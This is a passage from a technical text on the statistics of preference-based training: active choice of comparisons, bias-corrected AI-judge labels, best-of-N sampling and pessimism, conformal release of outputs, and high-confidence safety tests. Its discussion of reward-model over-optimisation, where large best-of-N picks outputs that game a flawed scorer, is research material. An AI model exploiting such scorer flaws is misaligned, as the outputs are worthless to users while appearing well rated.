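Close comparisons aren't always informative, though. Suppose the reward has one feature, with a weight of 1. Two responses with the same feature value split annotators evenly, but Δφ is zero, so the label contains no information about the weight. The information, p(1 − p)Δφ², is 0.20 at Δφ = 1. It peaks at 0.44 near Δφ = 2.4, where p is 0.92, and falls to 0.17 at Δφ = 5. With several features, two responses can have equal rewards but very different feature values, and those pairs are especially useful.

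### D-optimal design

A design is a choice of which comparisons to label and how often to label each. Since H is a matrix, a developer needs a rule for ranking designs. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of H, which minimises the volume of the confidence region around the estimated weights. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prefer this criterion because it spreads information over all the weights, and an error in any of them can put responses in the wrong order.

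The best design depends on p, which depends on the unknown weights, so their algorithm alternates between estimating the weights and choosing comparisons. When annotators are equally reliable, it works as follows.

1. Label a small, varied set of pairs and estimate η.
2. Use the current estimate to compute H and to predict p for every available pair.
3. Give each pair the score p(1 − p) × Δφ·H⁻¹Δφ, and send the pair with the highest score to an annotator.
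4. Re-estimate η with the new label, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The score comes from a standard identity in which adding a comparison multiplies the determinant by one plus that comparison's score. The score's second factor, Δφ·H⁻¹Δφ, is the current variance of the estimated reward difference. The algorithm therefore selects pairs whose label is hard to predict and whose reward difference is still uncertain.

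Suppose the current estimate of η is (1, 0.5) and H is diagonal with entries 10 and 2, so the first weight is known more precisely than the second.

| Δφ | p | p(1 − p) | Variance of reward difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.40 | 0.042 |
| (0, 1) | 0.622 | 0.235 | 0.50 | 0.118 |
| (1, −2) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.10 | 0.525 |

The algorithm picks the third pair, whose responses have equal estimated rewards but differ in both features. Labelling it raises the determinant from 20 to 30.5.

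Re-estimating after every label is slow, so Liu and colleagues also tested a version that selects the top 50 or 100 pairs at once. In a simulation with 1,000 labels, batches of 50 cut the computing time from 1,001 seconds to 28 and increased the determinant of the estimate's covariance matrix by about a third.

### Choosing the annotator as well

Liu and colleagues choose the pair and the annotator jointly. They give each annotator a reliability c, as in the models of the previous section, and let it vary by topic. The preference probability becomes p = σ(c η·Δφ), and the first factor of the score becomes c²p(1 − p).

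The most reliable annotator isn't always the best choice. For a pair with a reward difference of 2, the factor that measures how informative a comparison is equals 0.049 when the annotator's reliability c is 0.5, 0.105 when c is 1 and 0.071 when c is 2. An annotator who almost never makes a mistake shows which response is better but not by how much, whereas the rate at which a less reliable annotator makes mistakes reveals the size of the difference. Liu and colleagues infer that developers shouldn't ask only lawyers about legal answers. Their theorem offers limited support for this, because it assumes that everyone shares the same reward function and that the developer knows each person's reliability. If the developer has the reliabilities wrong, the inferred size of the difference will also be wrong.

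In their simulation, with five features and 20 annotators, choosing both pairs and annotators gave by far the most precise estimates. They report precision at a fixed budget, not labels saved. One can convert the figures by assuming that the determinant of the covariance matrix shrinks as the fifth power of the number of labels, the usual large-sample rate for five weights. To match 1,000 labels chosen by the full method, a developer would then need about

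- 1,500 labels when choosing only the pairs,
- 3,400 when choosing only the annotators, and
- 8,100 when choosing both at random.

The gains on real data were smaller. Liu and colleagues took 42,306 comparisons from PRISM and grouped the annotators into 14 clusters and the questions into 22 topics. They used up to 5,000 labels to fit 3,072 weights on features from Google's Gemma 7B. With comparisons selected in batches of 50, the full method picked the better response on the easy AlpacaEval part of RewardBench 90.6% of the time, against 79.0% for random selection. On Python code, the figures were 58.0% and 53.4%.

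They also used each reward model to choose among the two to four answers that PRISM participants had rated for each question. The chosen answers had an average rating of 69.7 out of 100 with the full method and 68.7 with random selection. In the runs with batches of 100, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3. Batch size shouldn't affect random selection, so the change in its average from 68.7 to 69.3 suggests that much of the method's small gain is due to chance. The method also needs additional labels, collected beforehand, to estimate the reliabilities.

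### Sampling pairs for the policy

D-optimal design treats errors in all the weights alike, but some errors barely affect the trained policy. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) chooses comparisons according to their effect on J, the expected reward minus the KL penalty. It also generates the responses instead of picking pairs from a fixed pool.

PILAF samples pairs of responses using the current policy π and two variations on it. The first variation is proportional to π exp(r̂), where r̂ is the implicit reward, and shifts probability towards responses with high r̂. The second is proportional to π exp(−r̂) and shifts probability towards responses with low r̂. Half the time, both responses in a pair come from π. Otherwise, one comes from each variation. In the running example at the optimal policy with β = 1, the first variation gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and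 0.04, and the second is the reference policy.

Let s be the difference in implicit reward between two responses, so that the predicted preference probability is p = σ(s). In the exact version of the sampler, which also weights the prompts, the probability of drawing a pair is proportional to its probability under π multiplied by

2 + e^s + e^(−s) = 1/[p(1 − p)].

This cancels the p(1 − p) in the Fisher information. PILAF therefore draws more lopsided pairs than ordinary sampling, to make up for the small amount of information in each of their labels. The remaining information is proportional to the covariance of the reward's gradient under π. Near the best policy, the same matrix determines how much J falls when the parameters are slightly wrong, so the estimates are most precise where errors would reduce J most. The match is exact only if the current implicit rewards are correct.

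Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from HH-RLHF with β = 0.1. A reward model supplied the labels, following the Bradley-Terry formula. These are the results after a second round of iterative DPO:

| Sampling method | Reward | KL divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
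| One from the current policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

In the reported experiments, PILAF matched the final rewards of the other three methods with over 40% fewer labels. That saving applies only to the second round. In the first, the policy equals the reference policy and PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling, so the saving over two rounds of equal size is nearer 20%. Generating each pair with PILAF also takes about 1.5 times as much computation as with ordinary sampling. Since real annotators don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the saving in human labels could be smaller.

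### Confidence intervals for reward differences

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the developer chose the pairs in advance, the estimated weights are approximately normal in large samples. A 95% confidence interval for a reward difference is then

η̂·Δφ ± 1.96 √(Δφ·H⁻¹Δφ),

where η̂ is the vector of estimated weights. When 73 of 100 annotators choose A over B, the interval is 0.99 ± 0.44, which corresponds to a preference probability between 0.63 and 0.81. If Bradley-Terry is false, H⁻¹ is no longer the right variance. Statisticians can replace it with a "sandwich" estimate, but the interval then covers the compromise that the model converges to, not the true difference. Treating several pairs from one ranking as independent also makes intervals too narrow.

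Much of the theory concerns a fixed set of items, such as chess players or language models, each with its own score. The precision of the estimated scores then depends on which items are compared and how often. Variances combine like electrical resistances. Suppose A and B have each met C in 100 evenly matched comparisons but have never met each other. The estimated score difference between A and C has a variance of 0.04, as does the one between B and C. These add in series to give 0.08 for the difference between A and B. Adding 100 direct comparisons between A and B creates a parallel route and lowers the variance to 0.027.

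Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, use this effective resistance to bound the error for each pair of items in irregular networks. They also prove that estimated differences are asymptotically normal under an additional balancing condition. Earlier theorems often needed more uniform data. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes one that, for n items, requires at least (n log n)² comparisons of each linked pair, or about 212,000 with 100 items.

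These results don't apply directly to reward models. A typical preference dataset has two responses per prompt, so its network consists of separate pairs that are related only through shared features.

### Adaptive data and learned features

Choosing each comparison based on earlier labels can bias the estimates. Suppose a response has a true win rate of 50%, and a developer compares it once, then a second time only if it wins. The estimated win rate is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time. The average is 0.375, below the true rate, because a second comparison can lower the estimate after a win, but the developer never makes one that could raise it after a loss.

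Asymptotic normality can still hold if the selection rule's choices converge to stable proportions. Liu and colleagues prove this for their algorithm, whose choices converge to the D-optimal design, assuming a linear reward with fixed, bounded features and known reliabilities. Asymptotic normality may fail if a rule stops testing some options early or its proportions never stabilize.

If a developer trains the whole network on the comparisons, the formula above leaves out the error in the learned features. A large network also has far more parameters than there are labels, so H has no inverse. Freezing the network and fitting only the last layer makes the formula valid again, but the interval is then for the best linear approximation to the reward with those features. Even the PRISM experiment had fewer than two labels per weight, so large-sample theory is a rough guide. Liu and colleagues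 suggest replacing Δφ with the gradient of the reward difference with respect to the network's parameters, and approximating H. They leave guarantees for this extension to future work.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lets each language model's score vary with features of the prompt. It builds simultaneous confidence intervals for the differences between models, and these intervals also limit each model's possible rank. The theory assumes that the number of comparisons grows while the numbers of models and features stay fixed. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (2025) studies contextual comparisons that arrive one after another.

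*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) focuses on the reward function rather than model rankings and allows for differences between annotators. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe work of this kind that models reliability as a function of an annotator's background and gives guarantees for reward differences. Because reliability multiplies the reward, the likelihood is no longer concave, and an algorithm could stop at a poor local maximum. Liu and colleagues consider valid inference with adaptive data, uneven prompts and varied annotators largely an open problem.

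### Many AI labels and a few human ones

Language models can label comparisons far more cheaply than people, but collecting more of their labels makes the estimate more precise without removing their biases. AI judges tend to favour answers that are longer, appear first or come from models like themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers built to isolate such features, and found that the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The rate may be lower on ordinary pairs, which aren't designed to expose bias.

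Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to measure an AI judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose the judge compares two models' answers to 10,000 prompts and prefers the first model's answer 70% of the time. On another 500 prompts, labelled by both the judge and people, the judge again prefers the first model's answer 70% of the time, but people prefer it only 60% of the time. The corrected estimate is 70% minus the 10-point difference, or 60%.

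The 500 human labels alone would also have given 60%, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Adding the AI labels makes the estimate more precise, by an amount that depends on how often the judge and the human label disagree on the same pair. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's labels in both parts of the calculation by a weight chosen to minimise the estimate's variance.

| Disagreement | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, PPI++ | Human labels needed to match PPI++ |
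|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points | 1,290 |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 1.8 points | 730 |
| 40% | 2.8 points | 2.2 points | 510 |

At 40% disagreement, the full correction is less precise than ignoring the judge, and even with the best weight, 500 human labels give only as much precision as 510 would without the judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier labels influence which models annotators compare next. Its intervals remain valid when the preference model is wrong.

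### Correcting the training loss

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to policy training. Debiased DPO starts with the average DPO loss on N AI-labelled pairs. It then uses n pairs with both human and AI labels to calculate how much the loss changes when the AI label replaces the human one, and subtracts the average change. If different policies generated the two sets of responses, it weights the human-labelled pairs by a density ratio to match the AI-labelled set. These weights can be very unstable for long responses, but a developer can avoid them by asking people to label a random subset of the AI-labelled pairs.

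Xia and colleagues bound the trained policy's shortfall in expected reward, relative to the policy that DPO would learn from unlimited human labels, by a quantity of order

[√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + e_w √ν]/(βε),

where v measures the complexity of the policy class, ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, and e_w is the error in the density ratio. The constant ε is a lower limit on the reference policy's probabilities and on the density ratios. The proof also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards and a policy class that can express the true reward.

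Some human labels remain necessary because the second term doesn't disappear unless n grows, however large N becomes. In this bound, n human labels count as much as n/ν labels would without the judge, but ν can't be very small when people disagree with one another. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed 27% of the time, so a judge as good as another labeller would have ν near 0.27. As in other theorems, ε can be so small for long responses that the bound is useless.

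Like the loss that corrects for random label flips, the corrected loss has no lower bound. If the judge disagrees with the human label on a pair, the correction adds −βh/n to the loss, where h measures how far the policy favours the human choice. This term falls without limit as h grows. The judge's own label on that pair adds at most about βh/N, which is too little to offset it when N is larger than n. Assuming bounded rewards rules this out in theory, but in practice the developer has to stop training early.

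Debiased IPO corrects an estimate of total preference instead. It has the same structure as DRPO but uses an AI judge in place of a fitted preference model. If the developer knows which policy generated the human-labelled responses and that policy covers the relevant responses, the estimate is consistent even if the judge is permanently biased. Xia and colleagues prove that the estimate reaches the lowest possible variance when AI labels are plentiful, but only if the judge's probabilities converge to human preference probabilities.

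Debiased DPO was tested by flipping 40% of the labels in a dataset to imitate an AI judge, then restoring the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. In another test, a small Qwen model served as the judge and a larger one simulated the human labelers. The figures are win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all correct labels |
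|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| HH dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| HH dialogue, Qwen judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovers most of the loss from bad labels. However, Xia and colleagues didn't train a model on the correct 20% alone, so the results don't show that the AI labels helped. The calculation for prediction-powered inference suggests that labels with 40% disagreement may add almost nothing. Random flips are also easier to correct than a systematic bias toward long answers. The test with the Qwen judge is more realistic, but it measures agreement with another AI model.

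Debiased IPO's results were weaker. On Reddit summaries it won 71.7% of comparisons, slightly less than the 73.1% for the uncorrected IPO loss. Giving the human labels extra weight raised debiased IPO's win rate to 77.6%.

### From reward estimates to the trained policy

A confidence interval for one reward difference doesn't provide a guarantee for the policy trained on the same data, because training tends to favor responses whose rewards were overestimated (the winner's curse). A guarantee for the policy therefore needs a further proof.

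| Source | Guarantee for estimates | Guarantee for the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Score differences between fixed items | None |
| *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* | Score differences and ranks of models, by prompt | None |
| Liu and colleagues, active selection | Reward weights | Expected reward, for a pessimistic policy |
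| Feng and colleagues, PILAF | Parameters of the implicit reward | J, for the DPO policy |
| Xia and colleagues, debiased DPO | None separately | Expected reward |
| Xia and colleagues, debiased IPO | Total preference for a given policy | Total preference over the reference policy |

Liu and colleagues' policy guarantee, like Zhu and colleagues' bound for pessimistic policies, depends on how precisely the data determine the reward of the best policy's responses. D-optimal design minimises the volume of the whole confidence region, which usually makes this reward estimate more precise but doesn't ensure it. Feng and colleagues' guarantee for PILAF concerns the policy's value more directly. The shortfall in J shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of comparisons, but this is a large-sample result that requires Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy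 class containing the best policy.

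## Choosing among outputs without retraining

A developer can use a reward model without training the language model against it. Best-of-N sampling draws N independent responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Its variants make the choice less greedy, while other methods determine whether an output is good enough to release.

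### The best of N draws

If scores are continuous, so that no two responses tie, best-of-N beats a single response from the reference policy with probability N/(N + 1), or 0.941 when N = 16. The N candidates and the opposing response are all drawn from the same policy, so each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score. Best-of-N loses only when the opposing response scores highest, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1).

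Best-of-16 has a win rate of 0.941 against a single sample when the same reward model selects the response and decides the winner, but this figure doesn't measure quality. A reward model that assigned scores at random would produce the same win rate, while annotators would prefer the selected responses only half the time.

The distance from the reference policy has a similar derivation. Let u be the share of reference responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for the best of N draws it has density N u^(N−1). Best-of-N therefore multiplies a response's probability by N u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the returned responses. Since log u averages −1/N for the best of N, the result is

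log N + (N − 1)(−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16, that is about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that many papers treat this formula as exact, and proves that it is only an upper bound. If a prompt has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response is more likely than one in a million, the error at N = 16 is below 0.0005. The formula is therefore accurate for long answers but can be far off for yes-or-no answers. When ties are possible, N/(N + 1) is also an upper bound on the win rate.

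### How close it comes to the RLHF policy

In the running example, where A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, best-of-N returns A if any of the N draws is A, and returns C only if all N draws are C.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.488 | 0.387 | 0.125 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 1.97 | 1.47 |
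| Two-stage RLHF, β = 1 | 0.529 | 0.292 | 0.179 | 1.35 | 0.32 |

At β = 1, best-of-3 has a J of 1.00, close to the optimum of 1.03. But best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, so changing them to 200, 1 and 0 would not change its probabilities. RLHF also depends on their size, so it would then answer A almost every time.

Beirami and colleagues credit Yang and colleagues with showing that best-of-N achieves the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence in a theoretical limit. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives a formula for the divergence per token between best-of-N and the KL-penalised policy as responses grow long. In that limit, N grows exponentially with the length of the response, so generating that many samples is impractical for long answers. The result also concerns only how well best-of-N maximises a given reward, not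 whether the reward is right.

### Why more samples can lower quality

Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 responses from the reference policy have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining one in 1,000 has a true reward of 0 but contains a phrase that earns it the top score of 1. Best-of-N avoids these worthless responses with probability 0.999^N, and the best of N ordinary responses has an average reward of N/(N + 1), so the expected true reward is 0.999^N × N/(N + 1).

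| N | Chance of a worthless answer | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.37 |

Answers improve as more responses are drawn, up to 31, and then get worse, even though the reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.03. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern for best-of-n sampling.

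Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the problem for a single prompt, taking the reward model as given. Let ε be its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, R the largest possible reward, and C the coverage coefficient of the policy that best-of-N has to match (the average under that policy of its probability ratio to the reference). For large enough N, the shortfall in expected true reward is at most of order

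R · C · log(R/ε)/N + ε√N.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second term grows because best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by as much as N. Its own coverage coefficient can therefore reach N, and the Cauchy-Schwarz bound from the discussion of coverage then gives an error of ε√N.

The best N balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall of order (R · C · ε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N improves this dependence on ε in the worst case. They also prove that every method, however much computation it uses, has a shortfall of at least ¼ε√C on some problem. If the reward model's error falls to a tenth, this lower limit also falls to a tenth, but the best-of-N bound falls only to about 0.22 of its former value. Best-of-N reaches the faster rate when the largest probability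 ratio is limited, instead of the average one. Even then, the developer has to choose N well, and the right N can differ from prompt to prompt.

### Pessimism at the time of answering

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, applies the χ² penalty of χPO without any training. It aims to sample from

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{(r̂(x, y) − λ)/β, 0},

where r̂ is the estimated reward, β is the strength of the χ² penalty, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below λ never appear. Above λ, a response's weight (the factor multiplying π_ref) rises in a straight line with its score. The algorithm has three steps.

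1. Draw N responses, score them, and find the λ at which their weights average one.
2. Draw up to N more responses, and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R − λ)/β.
3. Return the first accepted response. If the algorithm rejects all N, return one further draw from the reference policy.

In the example with worthless responses, setting β = 0.02 gives λ = 0.80 and a largest weight of about 10. A worthless response is then chosen about 1% of the time, however large N becomes. The true expected reward is 0.92, slightly below the 0.94 of best-of-31, but it doesn't collapse when the developer draws more samples. Tuning β to 0.003 raises the expected reward to 0.95.

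The shortfall is at most of order ε√C + βC + ε²/β if N is at least of order R/β, ignoring logarithmic factors. Setting β = ε/√C reduces the bound to order ε√C, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee. True quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above the level the bound guarantees, but it can't fall below that level. The developer doesn't know ε or C, so in practice they have to tune β too.

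Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics, harder competition mathematics, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, generated the responses, and four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters scored them. With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to single responses, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences weren't statistically significant.

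The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers report it at its best β but fix N at 8,192 for best-of-N. However, they suspect that right-or-wrong tasks hide some of pessimism's advantage. If the target policy gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, the ratio of its probability to the reference policy's is the same for every answer it gives. The average and largest ratios are then equal, and best-of-N does well in theory.

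### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-N also draws N responses, but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β). A β near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large β gives the reference policy. As N grows with β fixed, the output approaches the KL-penalised policy of two-stage RLHF. With N = 2 and β = 1, the choice between the two responses follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so the output has the same distribution as the winning responses in a set of comparisons.

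Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

log( N / [1 + (N − 1)e^(−R/β)] ).

For N = 16 and R = 1, this bound is 0.90 at β = 1 and approaches log 16, or 2.77, as β goes to zero. In that limit it is looser than the bound of 1.84 for ordinary best-of-N, but it holds for every β.

For ordinary best-of-N, the bound on the shortfall in true reward depends on the reward model's largest error on any response. Softening replaces the largest squared error with an average that gives less weight to extreme errors, but it adds a term of β log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of the truly best response. The soft version has the better bound only if the reduction in the error term is larger than this added term. The error term also contains a factor of 1/√p, so if the best response has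 a probability of e^(−100), both bounds are too large to be useful as numerical estimates.

In the example with worthless responses, soft best-of-N at β = 0.1 settles at a true reward of 0.89 as N grows. Aminian and colleagues saw a similar benefit when a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered prompts from AttaQ, a dataset of questions meant to provoke harmful answers. With a weak reward model, best-of-N chose worse responses at large N, and softening reduced the decline. Another language model supplied the "true" reward, and the test covered only one policy and two reward models.

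### Paying once or paying for every answer

Two-stage RLHF needs a training run but then generates one response per answer, while best-of-16 generates and scores 16. If a training run takes as much compute as generating 15 million responses, and scoring takes none, RLHF uses less compute in total after a million answers. Best-of-N suits a developer who answers few prompts, changes reward models often or can't retrain the model.

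Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. RLHF has no such limit, so it can find good answers that the reference policy almost never gives, but also rare answers that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues note that in some cases no value of β gives the exact KL-penalised policy the guarantee that pessimism achieves. Imitating that policy by rejection sampling could also take around e^(R/β) draws per answer, compared with the order of R/β for the χ² penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, e^(R/β) is about 22,000 and R/β is 10.

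A developer can also do the extra sampling during training, instead of for every prompt at inference, by training a policy to imitate best-of-N. Meta did this for Llama 2 by fine-tuning it further on best-of-N responses, and Beirami and colleagues list several later methods. The trained policy then generates only one response per prompt. If it imitates best-of-N perfectly, it has the same win rate and KL divergence, and it repeats the reward model's mistakes just as often.

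### Releasing only some outputs

Best-of-N always returns an answer, even if all N are bad. Conformal alignment instead selects which of the model's outputs to release unchanged and leaves the rest for human experts. Gui, Jin and Ren designed the method in *Conformal Alignment* (2024) to keep the expected share of bad outputs among those released at or below a chosen level α.

The developer first needs outputs whose quality people have verified, each marked good or bad. The method then works as follows.

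1. Split the verified outputs at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Use the training set to fit a predictor that scores how likely an output is to be good.
3. Give each new output a p-value. This is one plus the number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high, divided by one plus the total number of calibration outputs.
4. Sort the p-values of the m new outputs, find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and release the k outputs with the smallest p-values. Statisticians call this step the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

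Suppose the calibration set has 99 outputs, 30 of them bad, and the developer wants to choose which of five new outputs to release, with α = 0.1.

| New output | Predicted score | Bad calibration outputs scoring as high | p-value | Limit, αk/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

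The developer releases the first three. Output 3's p-value of 0.05 means roughly 5% of all outputs are bad and score at least as high as it does. The expected number of such outputs among five new ones is 0.25, or 8% of the three released. Releasing the fourth as well would raise the estimate to 0.5 bad outputs in four, or 12.5%.

The guarantee holds on average over repeated draws of the calibration set and the new outputs. It doesn't mean that each released output has a 90% chance of being good, or that every batch is at most 10% bad. If one of the three released outputs is bad, the bad share in that batch is a third. A batch with no releases counts as 0% bad, so if the method releases something only half the time, the batches with releases could average 20% bad. The limit also doesn't apply separately to each topic or group of users.

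### What exchangeability requires

The theorem requires each new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent prompts from the same population, answered by the same system and judged by the same standard, meet this condition. The theorem makes no assumption about the language model or the predictor's accuracy, so a poor predictor reduces the number of good outputs released, but the guarantee still holds.

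A cut-off chosen using old labels can stop working when the users or prompts change. Suppose that at launch 45% of outputs score above the cut-off, with 42% good and 3% bad, so about 6.7% of released outputs are bad. New users then ask harder questions, and the figures become 39% and 6%. The share of outputs that pass is still 45%, but 13.3% of those released are now bad. Because the method relies on the old labels, this change would go undetected until new outputs were labelled.

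Changing how the system answers has the same effect. If a developer calibrates on single responses and then switches to best-of-16, the outputs will include more responses with inflated scores. Verifying a fresh sample of best-of-16 outputs would restore the guarantee.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and repeated each experiment 500 times. The realised share of bad answers stayed within the target at every level they tried. At α = 0.05, the method released about half of the correct answers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but almost none from OPT-13B, an older model that was wrong about half the time. Asking a model for its confidence and releasing answers above 1 − α did not keep the share of bad answers within the target, because the models were overconfident. Agreement among 20 answers to the same question was a better predictor,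 but measuring it requires generating all 20.

They also applied the method to reports that a model wrote from chest X-rays. The error again stayed within its target, and about 500 verified examples were enough for both tasks. However, the labels came from software rather than people. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. A report counted as good if at least 12 of the 14 findings that a program extracted from it matched those extracted from a radiologist's report. The researchers acknowledge that the program's results can differ from human judgement, so the experiments confirm the error control for the software's labels but not for doctors' verdicts.

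### Safety tests during training

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, certify a whole policy instead of individual outputs. Their method, HC-RLHF, does retrain the model. It fits a reward model to comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model to comparisons of harmfulness, then splits the prompts in two. On the first part, it trains a policy to maximise reward while keeping a deliberately inflated estimate of the average cost below a threshold τ. On the second part, it runs a safety test, computing

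average cost + t · s/√m,

where m is the number of test prompts, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t distribution. If this upper bound is at most τ, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

If τ = 0 and the test gives an average cost of −0.15 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% upper confidence bound with 400 prompts is −0.03, so the policy passes. With the same average and standard deviation but only 100 prompts, the bound is 0.10, so the policy fails.

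By the theorem, the probability that the method returns a policy whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. This probability is over the random data, and is not the chance that a policy that passed is unsafe. If nearly all the candidates are slightly unsafe, a large share of those that pass will be too. Repeated testing also weakens the protection. A developer who keeps training barely unsafe policies and tests each on fresh prompts with δ = 0.05 has a better than even chance of passing one within 14 attempts.

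A policy can also meet a limit on average cost while occasionally producing disastrous responses. If 99% of responses have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a threshold of zero. Conformal alignment could hold back some of the high-cost responses, but it wouldn't make the policy produce fewer of them.

A deeper problem with the threshold is that comparisons identify only differences between costs. Adding 10 to every cost would fit the harmfulness labels equally well, but a policy with an average cost of −0.49 would then fail. Safe RLHF, the method on which HC-RLHF builds, adds loss terms that push costs up for harmful responses and down for harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues drop these terms and use only the Bradley-Terry loss. The theorem still holds for the cost model's scores, but nothing in the labels makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe.

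In the main test of its guarantee, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe policy, by the cost model's standard, in 30 runs on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1. Thirty independent successes would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, only just within the 10% limit that δ sets. But the runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. In a second experiment, which trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model once at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30, and less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29.

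The t-based bound assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large test set. If costs have known limits, Hoeffding's inequality gives a more conservative bound without that assumption. Neither bound accounts for a change in prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful requests may become more common after deployment, and that users may rephrase them to evade detection.
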